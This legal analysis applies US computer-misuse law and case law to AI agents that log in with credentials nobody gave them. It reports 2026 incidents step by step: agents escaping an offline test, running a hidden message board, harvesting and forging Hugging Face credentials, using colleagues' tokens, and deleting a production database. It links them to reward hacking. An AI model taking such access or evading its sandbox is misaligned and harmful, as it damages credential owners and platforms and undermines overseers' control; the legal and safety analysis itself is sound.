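# Computer-misuse law and AI agents that log in with credentials they find

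## Working credentials, AI agents and the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Computer-misuse law forbids people to enter or damage computer systems without permission. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, 18 U.S.C. § 1030. The United Kingdom has the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and Australia and the EU countries have similar laws. Their drafters had human intruders in mind.

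In 2026 two of the largest AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their agents had entered other people's systems with passwords and keys that nobody had given them. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on computers as well as write text. Some of these agents broke into systems, which is legally fairly simple, but often the agent had just found a password or key that still worked. American courts have argued for decades about people who log in with somebody else's working password, and agents add a difficulty because there may be no person who chose to log in.

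### Credentials, and why an agent would try one

A credential is a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof of who is asking. People type passwords, while programs mostly use keys and tokens, which are long strings that a service generates for a customer and the customer's software sends with every request. The service usually checks only the string, so a request from the customer looks the same as one from a thief or from software that found the string in a file. Each token has a scope, the set of things it permits (such as reading or deleting files), and a lifetime, which may be a few minutes or may last until somebody cancels it. "Rotating" a credential means cancelling the old one and issuing a new one.

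Live credentials become public mostly through haste. A programmer pastes a key into source code to get something working, then publishes the code. Deleting the key afterwards does little good, because GitHub, the main site for sharing code, keeps the old copy in its version history. People also paste error logs and settings files into pastebins, which are sites for sharing text, and other sites archive the pastes. Datasets compiled from public code or text may include the keys. Other credentials stay inside the company, in a settings file on a developer's laptop or in a colleague's folder on a shared drive. Outsiders can't see them, but an agent working on that machine can read them like any other file.

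An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, the software around it runs the command, and the output goes back to the model as text for it to use in writing the next one. If a service refuses a request because nobody has logged in, the model receives that refusal as text too. A person who gets that message will usually ask someone for access, but a model that its developer has trained hard to finish tasks may look for another way in. Access tokens are easy to spot because many services begin theirs with a fixed prefix, and trying one takes a single line of code.

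In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI traced its agents' behavior to training. It described a long-standing problem called reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward in a way the designers never intended. One agent, for instance, had to put a particular time stamp on a post on a test website. The page had no button for that, so the agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there, and the training process rewarded it for the result. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the model that drove the intrusion. Task difficulty made the behavior worse. Of the 898 tasks in the test where the trouble started, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198.

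Those numbers measure probing and chatter but do not count found credentials, so OpenAI's link between the training runs and the logins is an inference, though a sensible one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a similar view of its own agents in a September 2026 assessment. It calls the trait recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Tuquero (2026) interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. Russell found nothing mysterious here: "it's no different from a chess program beating me at chess."

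OpenAI reran its test with the system prompt and surrounding software that its paying customers get, and its preliminary result was that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This bears on who should be held responsible for an AI agent's login, because the party that writes the instructions can apparently prevent many such logins.

### Four parties and four kinds of credential

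Nearly every case involves four parties. The *lab* is the company that builds the AI model. The *operator* is the person or company that sets an agent to work on a task. The *platform* is the service that issues the credential and runs the system it opens. The *credential owner* is the person or company the platform issued it to.

One company can fill several of these roles. A lab that tests its own agent is also the operator. A business that runs an agent on its own files may be both operator and credential owner, in which case the platform may be the only outsider with a grievance, or there may be none. A vendor can also sit between the developer and the operator. Cursor, for example, sells coding software that runs on other companies' models. It neither built the model nor set the task, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four roles.

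The kind of credential matters as much as the parties do.

A *supplied credential* is one that someone gave the agent for its task. OpenAI gave its agents a shared login to Artifactory, its internal store of software packages, so that they could fetch the packages they needed. In May 2026 the agents began using the login to leave notes for one another, and the notes grew into a message board. The login permitted this without any security flaw, but OpenAI had not thought of it.

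A *misplaced credential* is one that an agent finds in files or systems where it is allowed to work, but that nobody gave it. Anthropic described a case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing and safety document it published with the model in February 2026. The model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, on the computer where it was running, and used the token to ask a help bot in a public channel, posting from its user's account. Anthropic had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, but nobody had offered it the Slack account.

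A *publicly exposed credential* is one that anyone on the internet can read. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that OpenAI's agents had searched the open web for exposed keys and used them to pull data from a crime-statistics site run by the FBI. One key was on an obscure GitHub page. The statistics were already public and almost anyone could get a key, so the researchers described the result as getting around the site's restrictions on bots, not as hacking a private database.

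A *harvested credential* is one taken from a system after breaking into it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, harvested application and infrastructure credentials from a real company during a security exercise. The model was supposed to attack a fictional company with the same name.

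Some credentials are hard to classify. In another exercise from that post, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and then read credentials from a debug page that a company had left open to the internet. Anyone could have opened that page, so by definition the credentials were publicly exposed, although Anthropic lists reading them among the model's attack techniques. The classification depends on where the credential was when the first agent obtained it, so a harvested token still counts as harvested after that agent passes it to a second one that never broke into anything.

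### The Hugging Face intrusion, credential by credential

Hugging Face is a platform where researchers and companies publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether its models can find and exploit security flaws, with its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were meant to stay offline, but they got out, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and went to get them. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with GPT-5.6 Sol also taking part. OpenAI had developed both models and was operating the agents.

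The use of other people's credentials began two months earlier. On May 13 an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't find. It searched the web for the file's name and contents, guessed that the file might have come from Hugging Face, and looked for it there using a Hugging Face user's token that was already public. OpenAI does not say who the user was, where the token was available, or whether it gave access to anything that an anonymous visitor couldn't see.

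On May 26, agents in unrelated research went further, finding six exposed Hugging Face user tokens and starting to write with them. In a little over an hour, starting at 20:04 UTC, they added a file to a repository tied to one user's account and used the same token to request a new private dataset. They also set up a small relay program on Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that runs users' applications, and requested access to two restricted benchmark datasets. Then they used a second user's account to set up another relay. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity is connected to the July intrusion, but either way someone else's software had access to the six owners' accounts.

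The next credential belonged to a user of a different service, which stores software packages and images for developers and which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Agents found the login in a public pastebin archive at 18:14 UTC on July 9 and had used it to upload their first file by 18:59. For the next four days they used the account to store intercepted data, attack code and more credentials. One GPT-5.6 agent also put a new label on an item in an existing repository. OpenAI has found no sign that the activity affected the service's own systems or data beyond that account.

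On the morning of July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the site. It confirmed that the accounts had write access, which in practice means sending the tokens to the platform and checking the response. It then posted all 14 to a message board like those the agents had built in May, where agents in later test runs could find them. Independent investigators at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, counted around 1,200 agents communicating on the board and around 700 involved in the Hugging Face attack, according to Tuquero. A GPT-5.6 agent tested some of the exposed user credentials and created a new repository with them.

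Up to this point every outside credential in the story was one that its owner, or somebody else, had left in public. On July 11 that changed. An agent got one of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that run the live service, to hand over its own configuration, which included credentials. Less than half an hour later they were on the message board. From then until July 13 the agents used each set of harvested credentials to reach the next. OpenAI's account contains, among others, these:

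| Taken from Hugging Face | What agents did with it |
|---|---|
| A credential for a production dataset server (July 11) | Another agent, running GPT-5.6, picked it up from the message board and read ten protected rows of a dataset |
| A secret for the tool that manages access to server clusters (July 11) | Listed about 54 destinations and got administrator-level read access to one cluster's inventory |
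| A key to the corporate private network (July 11) | Joined an outside machine to that network, then downloaded source code through it |
| Tokens for the staff messaging system (July 11 and 12) | Confirmed that they worked |
| A platform token (July 12) | Opened an internal storage bucket |
| Material for signing tokens (by July 12) | Forged a new token and downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account |
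| A key to the code repositories (used July 13) | Changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal to alter the code, which never went into Hugging Face's software |

The agents also collected production database credentials, a cloud service key and dozens of keys to other companies' services. They downloaded four private code repositories in all. The forged token is an odd case because nobody had issued it, but it belongs with the harvested credentials because the material that made it convincing came from Hugging Face's own systems.

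Not every entry required a credential. A customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, had put an application on the internet that required no login, and the agents took it over and used it as a base. OpenAI says Modal's own platform was not compromised. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's July 28 update, issued before the full report, put the total outside the main intrusion at four accounts on four services.

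On July 19 the agents also used stolen internal tokens to read 956 entries in OpenAI's own store of passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This was technically the same conduct that Hugging Face suffered, but it has almost no legal significance because OpenAI was the lab, the operator, the credential owner and the victim.

The two companies also worked out from credentials that they were looking at the same event. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in the files they had preserved from the borrowed warehouse account and called Hugging Face, which had already rotated two of those credentials during its response. OpenAI made its own announcement the next day. Tuquero reports that by early September Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and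 that he and 14 other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its documents.

Most of this relies on what OpenAI has said about its own agents. Hugging Face's investigation independently found the same warehouse account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, which is good support for the July part. There is no similar independent confirmation of the May logins.

### Other agents that used credentials nobody gave them

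The July intrusion happened during hacking tests with the safeguards removed, but Anthropic found smaller versions of the same behavior in ordinary office work. Besides the Slack token case, the Opus 4.6 system card describes one in which an employee asked the model to open a pull request, a proposal to change code, on GitHub. The model had no login. Instead of asking for one, it searched an internal system, found a GitHub token that it was aware belonged to a different user, and used that. Anthropic ran an automated monitor over roughly a tenth of the model's actions during internal use and found occasional further incidents of what it calls "aggressively acquiring authentication tokens."

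The Slack token belonged to the person the model was working for, who could have handed it over, so the only complaint is that no one asked. The GitHub token, however, belonged to someone with no part in the task. Everyone involved seems to have worked for Anthropic, so a lawsuit was unlikely, but doing the same thing to a stranger's account would directly raise the question of permission.

The best-known case outside the labs is the PocketOS deletion. PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting platform. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an agent in Cursor's coding tool, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored beside it. The agent had been given a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of the system that developers use for testing. It hit a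 credential mismatch there and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in an unrelated file. PocketOS said the token was there so that staff could add and remove web domains.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, gives the platform's side and doesn't claim that anything malfunctioned. The request carried a valid token, and Railway's system "honored it the same way it would" for any automated script. The token had Railway's widest scope, which covered everything in the account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the sign-up flow didn't make it obvious which scope to pick. Deletion through that channel took effect immediately, while the website gave customers 48 hours to change their minds. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay everywhere.

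The PocketOS case looks like the mildest of all, because the company's agent used its own token on its own data, but it did more immediate damage than most of the others. It is easy to find fault with several parties. PocketOS left a powerful token in a file, Railway made that kind of token the easy one to create, and Cursor and Anthropic together supplied an agent that went looking for it. It is much harder to say whether any of this was "unauthorized access", since PocketOS was the only party that could give or refuse permission, and it had started the agent itself.

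Anthropic's test incidents are at the other extreme. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had got into real organizations' systems on four occasions during hacking exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. Unlike the GitHub token, these credentials were harvested, and the model had not known that the company existed until the scanner installed the package.

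In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, arguing that Claude had good reason to think everything it met was part of a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that explanation. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the actual run the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also reran the moment of decision with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on. It gave up the original route only when it was told outright that the host was live and on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7 behaved somewhat better in one respect, becoming much less likely to continue once Anthropic added clues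 that nobody had authorized the attack. These experiments are relevant to lawyers because they are about as close as anyone has come to measuring what an agent "knew" when it used a credential.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its four questions

The CFAA is both a criminal and a civil law. Its first subsection prohibits seven kinds of conduct, including accessing a computer to obtain information, accessing one to commit fraud, and damaging one. Federal prosecutors can bring charges over any of them, and over attempts and conspiracies. The basic offense, and the one closest to a login with a found credential, is to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or beyond one's authorization, and thereby obtain information. It covers every "protected computer", which Congress defined broadly enough to include almost any machine on the internet. A first offense usually carries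 up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for private gain or to further another crime, or took information worth more than $5,000. The subsection also prohibits trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, which could include an agent posting 14 tokens to a message board if that intent were present.

In 1994 Congress added a subsection that lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation and for an order to stop. The suit must normally be filed within two years. The plaintiff must also show one of a short list of serious harms, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring what it damaged. Prosecutors have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, while a private plaintiff needs only the balance of the evidence. Criminal and civil cases use the same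 definitions, so a ruling on what "authorization" means in a business dispute also affects what counts as a crime.

A court that has to apply this statute, or its counterparts abroad, to an agent's login will work through four questions.

The first question is whether there was access, and by whom. Checking whether a token works may already be access. If so, the agent that tested the 14 Hugging Face tokens had accessed 14 accounts before writing to any of them. But the CFAA applies to people and legal entities, and an agent is neither, so liability depends on finding a person or entity behind it.

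The second is whether the access was authorized. A working credential shows that the platform's software let the request through, and the dispute is over whether that amounts to permission. The answer should differ among the four kinds of credential. Nobody at Hugging Face or the security company would accept that a harvested key carried any permission, but permission is much more arguable for the PocketOS and Slack tokens.

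The third issue is intent. The basic offense requires intentional access, and OpenAI describes what its models did as unintended. That may be a complete defense, or the question may become what the company's staff knew by the time of the intrusion, since an internal team had watched agents get onto the internet without permission in late May.

The last issue is what harm followed. PocketOS lost its database for a time and Hugging Face lost private code, and both could probably show the required $5,000 in losses without much trouble. The six people whose tokens turned up on May 26 would have a harder time. The basic offense requires obtaining information, and although agents put things into at least two of their accounts, it is not clear that they took anything out.

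## Whether a working credential counts as permission

Whether a login with a found token was authorized depends on what counts as permission and who can give it. American judges have worked this out mostly in disputes about employees and former employees whose passwords still worked. The judges weren't thinking of AI agents, but their decisions give a fairly clear answer for most found credentials. The decisions help least when someone gave the agent the credential on purpose.

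### The statute's two phrases and the gates test

The basic CFAA offense covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information that way. Congress never defined "authorization", but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as entering a computer with permission and then using that access to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Roughly, "without authorization" applies to outsiders and "exceeds authorized access" to insiders.

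For years the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether insiders broke computer-misuse law when they viewed only what their login let them reach, but for an improper purpose. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had asked an acquaintance for a loan. The acquaintance went to the authorities, and the FBI arranged a sting in which he offered Van Buren around $5,000 to look up a license plate. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login. His department had trained him not to use the database for personal purposes, and prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access by breaking this rule. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

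The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, largely because of how it read the word "so". The government argued that "so" covered any limit on the circumstances in which a person may obtain information, including limits in a workplace policy. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, read it as referring to what the definition had just mentioned, obtaining the information through a computer one has permission to use. An employee who may open Folder Y therefore commits no offense by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but he does commit one by getting into Folder X, which is closed to him. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" and applied it to both phrases. A person either can or cannot enter the system, and either can or cannot enter a particular part of it.

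Barrett also pointed out that the CFAA defines "damage" and "loss" in terms of harm to data and systems, and looking up a license plate harms neither. If breaking a computer-use policy were a crime, she wrote, an employee who read the news on a work computer would be a criminal, and so might someone who embellished an online dating profile. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that nobody is "entitled" to information without proper grounds for getting it.

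The gates test was easy to apply to Van Buren because both sides agreed that the login was his own. The Court did not have to decide how the test applies to someone else's token. An agent that sends such a token gets in, but the platform meant the token to admit another person.

The Court also left open what counts as a gate, declining in footnote 8 to decide whether only technological, or "code-based", barriers qualify or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" can close a gate too. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, wrote in Lawfare that he was a bit disappointed, because footnote 9 seemed to him to suggest that authentication, the check on who is asking, might be what matters, but footnote 8 left the matter open. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* lists cease-and-desist letters and terms of service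 among the things that might or might not close a gate, though its author expects a narrow reading of the metaphor.

### Passwords that outlive the job, and passwords that colleagues lend

In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), an earlier case from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, LVRC sued Christopher Brekka under the CFAA for emailing its documents to himself while he worked there, and lost. LVRC had given him permission to use the computer, and the court held that permission depends on what the employer does, so an employee's disloyalty does not end it. A person acts without authorization if they never received permission, or if the employer has withdrawn it "and the defendant uses the computer anyway". LVRC also alleged that Brekka had logged in to one of its websites after he left. Nobody disputed that such a login would have been unauthorized, and judges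 have since disagreed about whether the court ruled on that point or only noted that the parties agreed.

*United States v. Nosal* (2016), also from the Ninth Circuit, is closer to the found token because the password worked but belonged to someone else. David Nosal and two colleagues left the recruiting firm Korn/Ferry to start a competitor, though Nosal temporarily stayed on as a contractor. After Korn/Ferry revoked their credentials, they persuaded a current employee to let them use hers and kept downloading from the company's database. The court upheld Nosal's conviction. It defined authorization as permission granted by an authority, which in a company's own system is the company. Korn/Ferry had withdrawn its permission, and the employee could not restore it by sharing her login. Judge Reinhardt dissented because he feared that the reasoning would criminalize ordinary password sharing.

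The Third Circuit, whose territory includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, partly addressed that fear in *NRA Group, LLC v. Durenleau*, issued in its final form in October 2025. Nicole Durenleau worked for a debt collector and was at home with COVID on the day a state license had to be renewed. She couldn't remember the password for the licensing site, so she phoned a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, and shared her own work login. Badaczewski logged in as Durenleau, opened a spreadsheet titled "My Passwords.xlsx", and sent her the password she needed. The next day Badaczewski emailed her the whole spreadsheet. Company policy forbade sharing credentials and storing passwords in readable form. After both women had complained of sexual harassment, the company sued them for computer fraud.

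The court ruled for the women, holding that, "absent evidence of code-based hacking", the CFAA does not cover current employees who break workplace rules about computers. Judge Ambro wrote that both women had access, even if company policies told them not to use it as they did. Their employer, NRA Group, argued in its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025) that the court had narrowed the statute against its plain wording. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 30, 2026 (Law360, *High Court Denies Debt Firm’s Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers*, 2026).

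One line in the opinion could help a defendant whose agent used a stranger's token. The court explained that Durenleau had access because she was an employee, "and Badaczewski with Durenleau's credentials," which, taken alone, would make any working password a form of permission. But the court had other reasons. Badaczewski was also an employee with authorized access to the company's systems, and Durenleau had asked her to log in. The court also treated an earlier case as wholly different. In that case, outsiders, whom the court described as "akin to hackers," had induced an employee to share protected information.

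Two months later the same judge removed most of the remaining doubt in the Third Circuit's *United States v. Frances Eddings* (2025). Jude Denis had started work for the Prostate Cancer Foundation, which put a link on her computer that opened a board member's email without showing her the password. She quit after a week in a dispute over the job. The link still worked, and a month later she began reading the email and passing documents to her friend Frances Eddings, who threatened to publish them unless the foundation paid. A jury convicted both women, but the appeals court threw out Eddings's conviction because the foundation had given Denis permission and had done nothing to withdraw it. Denis's resignation did not withdraw that permission, because it was her act and not the foundation's.

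Eddings had asked the court to hold that permission lasts until the employer locks the person out. The court refused, writing that access "is neither necessary nor sufficient for authorization." For example, a worker whose password has lapsed may still have permission, while a hacker who gets in does not. The court also pointed to the CFAA's ban on trafficking in passwords, which would make little sense if having a working password meant having permission.

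This case is the best authority against treating a found token as permission, even though the government lost. Denis kept her permission because the foundation had once given it to her. Nobody had given the May 26 agents permission to use the six Hugging Face accounts, so there was none to withdraw.

### Keys that a server or a web page hands out

In all of these employment cases, a person gave the login to somebody. An agent more often gets its credential from a machine that gives it out by mistake. The best-known prosecution on such facts is that of Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer. A server rented from Amazon's cloud can request temporary keys to the customer's stored files from an internal address. Some customers had misconfigured their firewalls, which would forward an outsider's request to that address and send back the keys. Thompson scanned for customers with this mistake,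 collected the keys and used them to copy data, including records on more than 100 million people from the bank Capital One alone. She also used some customers' machines to mine cryptocurrency.

Paige Thompson's lawyers argued that she had bypassed nothing, because the servers did what their owners had configured them to do. The judge let the charges go to trial, and in June 2022 a jury in Seattle convicted her of wire fraud and several counts of unauthorized access. Juries don't give reasons, and the Ninth Circuit's 2025 review concerned only her sentence, so the verdict sets no precedent on this question. It does show that twelve people who heard the "the server gave it to me" defense in detail were not persuaded. An agent used much the same method on July 11, 2026, when it got a Hugging Face production server to disclose the server's configuration, including credentials.

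The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Sullivan* (2025) raised the issue indirectly. Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer, and prosecutors charged him with covering up a 2016 break-in. One charge was misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony, so the government had to prove that the break-in itself was a felony. Hackers had got into Uber's private GitHub account, found keys to its Amazon storage in the code there, and downloaded the names and license numbers of about 600,000 people. Uber paid them $100,000, and in return they signed an agreement that recast the episode as research under Uber's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws.

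Sullivan argued that this agreement authorized the access after the event, which would leave no felony for him to conceal. The court disagreed. "Without authorization" modifies the present-tense verb "accesses", so what counts is whether the person had permission at the moment of access. The court added that if companies could grant permission retroactively, they could also revoke it retroactively, which could turn an honest researcher's permitted test into a crime. Hackers could also steal data and then demand retroactive permission as part of the ransom. The Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's appeal (*Order List*, June 29, 2026).

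Agents act in seconds, but their operators often learn what they did weeks later, so the natural response to a questionable login is to ask the account's owner to approve it afterwards. Under *Sullivan*, that approval cannot change whether the login was authorized, though an owner who gives it may well decide not to sue.

The opinion also contains the closest match to a publicly exposed token. In 2014, a hacker found one of Uber's Amazon keys in code on a public GitHub page and used it to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. The judges treat this as hacking without discussing whether it was. They call the 2016 breach "the same type of breach" and describe the use of stolen credentials in 2016 as "a typical CFAA violation." But no charge against Sullivan depended on whether the 2014 breach was a crime, so the court's description is only a strong hint that it was.

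### Kerr's agency test and the house key

The court decisions establish that permission has to come from someone with the power to give it. They are less clear on how far permission extends when its holder gives a login to someone else. Kerr proposed a rule for that in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) and restated it in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026). Under his rule, someone who receives credentials from an authorized user is authorized if and only if he is acting as her agent, in the older legal sense of a person who acts on another's behalf. American agency law does not treat software as capable of being an agent in this sense, so when an AI agent uses a borrowed login, the rule applies to whoever set it to work.

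Kerr compares a credential to a house key. In an old case, *Douglas v. Humble Oil & Refining Co.*, a business owner who was going away left his house key with an employee so that the employee could feed the pets. Kerr writes that physical trespass depends on whether an entry falls within the zone of permission the owner granted. An employee with the key has permission to enter to feed the pets but not to search the desk, even though the key opens the door for anyone at any hour.

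The agency test gives the same results the courts reached. Badaczewski was running an errand for Durenleau, so Durenleau's permission covered her. The colleague at Korn/Ferry lent her password to people who were using it to build their own business, so they were not acting for her. The *Eddings* court noted in a footnote that its reading fits Kerr's broader theory, in which the CFAA adopts common attitudes about what counts as an uninvited entry, but it did not adopt the agency test itself.

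One fair objection to Kerr's test is that asking whether a borrower is acting for the owner is asking about purpose, which the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren* does not matter. But Van Buren had his own permission, which his bad motive did not cancel. A borrower has only the lender's permission, so the question is what the lender allowed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, dissenting in *Eddings*, gave a similar example. A man gives his girlfriend his email password so that she can send out a party invitation. Years later, after they break up, she finds the password still saved in her browser and logs in to take documents that she uses to try to hurt him. The judge thought a jury could find that access unauthorized, because the permission ended with the invitation.

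Kerr's test is weakest where the account owner and the platform disagree. An account owner can give others only the access the platform allows her, and many platforms forbid sharing logins. The Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform's explicit refusal could make access unauthorized even though the users had agreed to it. Without such a refusal, a user who shares a login against the terms of service breaches a contract, and footnote 8 of *Van Buren* leaves open whether the CFAA also applies.

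### Whether publishing a token opens the gate

The best argument for the agents' logins of May 2026 starts from *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ, a data analytics company, was copying LinkedIn members' public profiles and wanted to continue after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage of the case. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarizes the decision, scraping publicly available data is not access without authorization. A page that anyone can open has no access restriction to violate.

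Suppose a customer has pasted a live token into a public web page, which anyone may lawfully read. The platform admits whoever sends that token, and an agent that sends it has guessed no password and exploited no flaw. One could argue that by publishing the token the customer made a private account public, just as if she had switched off the login. Courts read criminal statutes narrowly when the wording is doubtful, and the Third Circuit in *Durenleau* looked for evidence of code-based hacking. Some published credentials are also meant as invitations, such as a demonstration login on a software product's front page or a wifi password on a café wall.

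The reply is that *hiQ* covers reading the page but not using the token found on it. Reading the page is like reading a LinkedIn profile. Sending the token opens a second computer, or at least a closed part of one, which the platform restricts to the account's owner by requiring a token. The *hiQ* opinion itself supports this distinction. In the passage that *Sullivan* quotes, the Ninth Circuit wrote that a violation occurs when someone circumvents a computer's general access rules, "such as username and password requirements". The platform's rule is that each customer logs in to her own account, and the software checks the password only because it has no better way to identify her. An agent that sends someone else's valid password therefore breaks the rule, although its defenders will argue that a valid password satisfies the requirement.

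Kerr's comparison applies easily here. Someone who drops her house key in the street, with the address on the tag, has been careless but has not invited anybody in, and the finder isn't acting on her behalf. The café's password differs because the owner meant people to use it. The two are usually easy to tell apart, since a demonstration login comes with a sentence offering it to visitors and a leaked one is usually in a settings file or an error log. The six tokens of May 26, the 14 in the public dataset and the pastebin login all look like leaks. Legal writers who mention such cases in passing also tend to assume there is no permission. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a hypothetical in which AI agents get onto a defense contractor's network by entering default credentials, which are about as public as passwords can be, and the FBI treats it as a felony.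 But the paper uses the story to make a different point and does not argue for the FBI's view.

The argument from *hiQ* is stronger for the key to the FBI's crime statistics. Almost anyone could get such a key, and the data were already public. The key seems meant to identify users and perhaps slow down heavy ones, rather than to keep the statistics from anyone. A court applying *hiQ* might reasonably say that a site offering free keys to anyone who asks "generally permits public access". But in an example from *Van Buren*, a person who hacks into an electronic personnel file cannot excuse himself by showing that he could have picked up a paper copy down the hall. The outcome probably depends on whether the judge sees the key as a way to keep people out or as a way to record who visits. The first Hugging Face login, on May 13, raises a similar doubt, because that token may not have given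 access to anything that was closed to anonymous visitors.

### Applying the cases to agents

The decisions discussed so far are all about people. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, August 3, 2026) reported that no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models. A few days earlier, Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) found no cases on criminal liability for hacking that an AI agent does on its own. What follows is therefore a prediction based on those decisions. It also assumes that a court can attribute the login to a person or company, which is a separate problem.

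Harvested credentials are the easy case because nobody gave permission to use them, and under *Sullivan*, using stolen keys on private servers is ordinary hacking. It shouldn't matter that the agent using the key often wasn't the one that took it. A GPT-5.6 agent picked up a Hugging Face server credential from the message board and read ten protected rows. The agent hadn't broken into anything itself, but neither had Nosal's colleagues, who got their password from a willing friend. They lacked the company's permission, just as the agent lacked Hugging Face's. The forged token is no better, since it differs from the other credentials only in that the agents made it themselves.

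A publicly exposed credential probably does not count as permission either, apart from the exceptions discussed above for credentials the owner meant to publish and keys that guard public data. This is less certain, because the only example in the appellate decisions covered here is the 2014 Uber breach, and no one litigated it. The owner's carelessness is a poor defense to a charge of unauthorized access.

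Misplaced credentials need more care because the agent has permission to be where it finds them. For example, an operator may let an agent read the files on a laptop, one of which contains a token for another computer. In *Van Buren*'s terms, the laptop is Folder Y, the area the agent may access. But permission to read the token is not permission to use it on the other computer. The remaining questions are who could have given that second permission and whether the operator was acting for that person.

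Unauthorized access looks like a bad fit for the PocketOS deletion, unless a court were to regard the login as Cursor's or Anthropic's own act. PocketOS owned the token and the data and had set the agent to work, so only its permission was in question. Its staff meant the token only for managing web domains, but the token gave access to the whole account, and under *Van Buren* improper use of a folder one is allowed to open is not a CFAA violation. PocketOS may have other claims.

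The two cases inside Anthropic are harder to classify. The Slack token belonged to the person the agent was working for, and the agent used it to ask a question that would help with that person's task. Under Kerr's test this is close to an errand, though the user had never asked anyone to post in his or her name, and approval afterwards would come too late under *Sullivan*. The GitHub token belonged to an uninvolved colleague who, unlike the account holder in *Durenleau*, had not given permission by phone. A defendant could still argue that the employer's permission is what counts in a workplace, and that here the employer was itself running the agent. If the token had belonged to another company, that defense would not be available and the case would look like any other use of a stranger's password.

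Supplied credentials are the hardest case, because *Van Buren* protects someone who has real permission and abuses it. Suppose a company gives an operator's agent a login to its accounting system for drafting invoices. The login also opens the payroll records, and the agent reads them all. If the company issued the login as the operator's own account, *Van Buren* applies. The login gave access to the payroll records, and the instruction to stick to invoices was only a policy about purpose, so there is no violation. But if a manager at the company lent the agent her personal login for the same job, Kerr's test applies. Reading the payroll records was not part of that job, so the access was unauthorized. It seems strange for the crime to depend on whose name is on the account when the agent did the same thing in both versions, but the two lines of authority lead to that result.

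Technical limits can narrow what a credential permits. If the company had issued a token whose scope covered only invoices, and the agent had found a way around that limit, the payroll records would be off limits in *Van Buren*'s sense. The Supreme Court objected that the government's reading would make criminal liability depend on how private parties drafted their policies, but a purely code-based reading makes it depend on how they set their permissions. Many of them choose the widest scope because it is the easiest, as PocketOS seems to have done. The package-store login that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board is a mild example. If an outside company had supplied that login, it would have had little basis for a complaint under either of the CFAA's phrases. The statute separately punishes anyone who intentionally causes damage without authorization, and that offense can apply to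 a person who entered lawfully, but an agent that causes damage by mistake lacks the required intention.

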